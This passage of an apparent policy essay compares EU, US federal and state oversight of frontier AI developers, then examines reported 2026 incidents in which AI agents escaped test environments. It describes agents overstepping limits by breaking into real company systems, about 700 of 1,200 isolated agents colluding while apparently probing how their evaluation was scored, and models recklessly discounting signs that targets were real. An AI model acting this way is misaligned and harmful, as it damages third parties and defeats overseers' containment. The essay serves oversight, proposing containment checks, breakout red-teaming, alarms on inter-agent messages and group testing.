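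How much the Commission will test is less clear. It plans to focus its enforcement on whether companies that signed its voluntary code of practice are following it, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Unless the Commission also evaluates models, this enforcement could become another check on procedures. Some lawyers also argue that the law's exemption for research includes a developer's internal tests, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the law would not cover the stage at which the 2026 incidents happened.

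In the United States, testing by the federal government is voluntary. Trump signed an order on 2 June setting up a review of frontier models before release, PPC Land reported, but developers may decline to take part. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposal to require testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. Under that proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concluded that such a requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. It also suggested that, with so few developers, the government could do the assessments faster than a new industry of private assessors could.

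California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and information about their models' abilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for any company the law covers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced in December 2025 that the state would create an oversight office for AI developers within its Department of Financial Services, which analysed the Apple Card data. The department already examines banks, so it may be the first American agency to oversee both banks and AI developers.

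| Arrangement | Legally binding on developers | What the overseer gets | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes | Information, incident reports and its own evaluations | Can restrict access to the EU market |
| June 2026 US order | No | Models that developers submit before release | None |
| California and New York laws | Yes | Published frameworks and risk information | No approval needed before release |
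| White House accord | No | Promises of internal and external audits | None |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Employee-like access | None |

None of the five combines resident staff, a legal right to stay and the power to stop a model. Amodei's November plan would come closest if Congress passed all of it.

### What would have exposed the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a testing environment and broke into another company's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had been communicating with one another. About 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

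Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's models entered real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting signs that their surroundings were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly.

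Reading documents beforehand would probably have falsely reassured a supervisor. A test plan would have described the environment as isolated, because the companies thought it was. TD Bank's reviewers made a similar mistake when they reported that the bank's monitoring covered payments it didn't cover.

Checking whether the control worked would have been much more useful, at least at Anthropic. Before each test, an engineer could have tried to reach an outside website from inside the test environment. With the faulty configuration, the attempt would have succeeded and revealed the problem within minutes. A supervisor could have asked for the record of that check or watched someone do it.

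The same check might not have been enough at OpenAI, because the environment could have blocked an ordinary connection and still had a weakness that an agent could find if it kept trying. A better test would have been to have skilled people or other agents try to break out of a closed copy of the environment. OpenAI could also have set up an alarm for messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated. The alarm might have gone off only after the agents had begun to cooperate, but perhaps early enough to stop them.

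Records of outcomes could have helped if smaller versions of the same behaviour had appeared in earlier tests, but it is not publicly known whether any developer had recorded such warnings before July. Amodei reports that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, so a supervisor with access to several developers would be well placed to notice a pattern. Incident reports are therefore worth requiring even when nobody was hurt.

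Direct tests could have revealed the models' recklessness as well as the weak containment. For example, a supervisor could put an agent in a closed environment, tell it that everything is simulated, and then plant increasingly clear signs that one of its targets is a real company. An agent that kept attacking would fail the test without harming anyone. The danger in this case was that models would behave worse because they believed they were being tested, whereas bank examiners and AI researchers usually worry that a model will behave better because it recognises a test.

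A supervisor would also have to test agents in groups. Suppose each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to look for a way out. A hundred separate trials would have about a 10% chance of revealing this behavior, but in a group of 1,200, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one agent tried. If the agents could talk to each other, one that succeeded could show the rest how. A supervisor who tested single agents could accurately measure how rarely each one misbehaved and still badly underestimate what the group would do.
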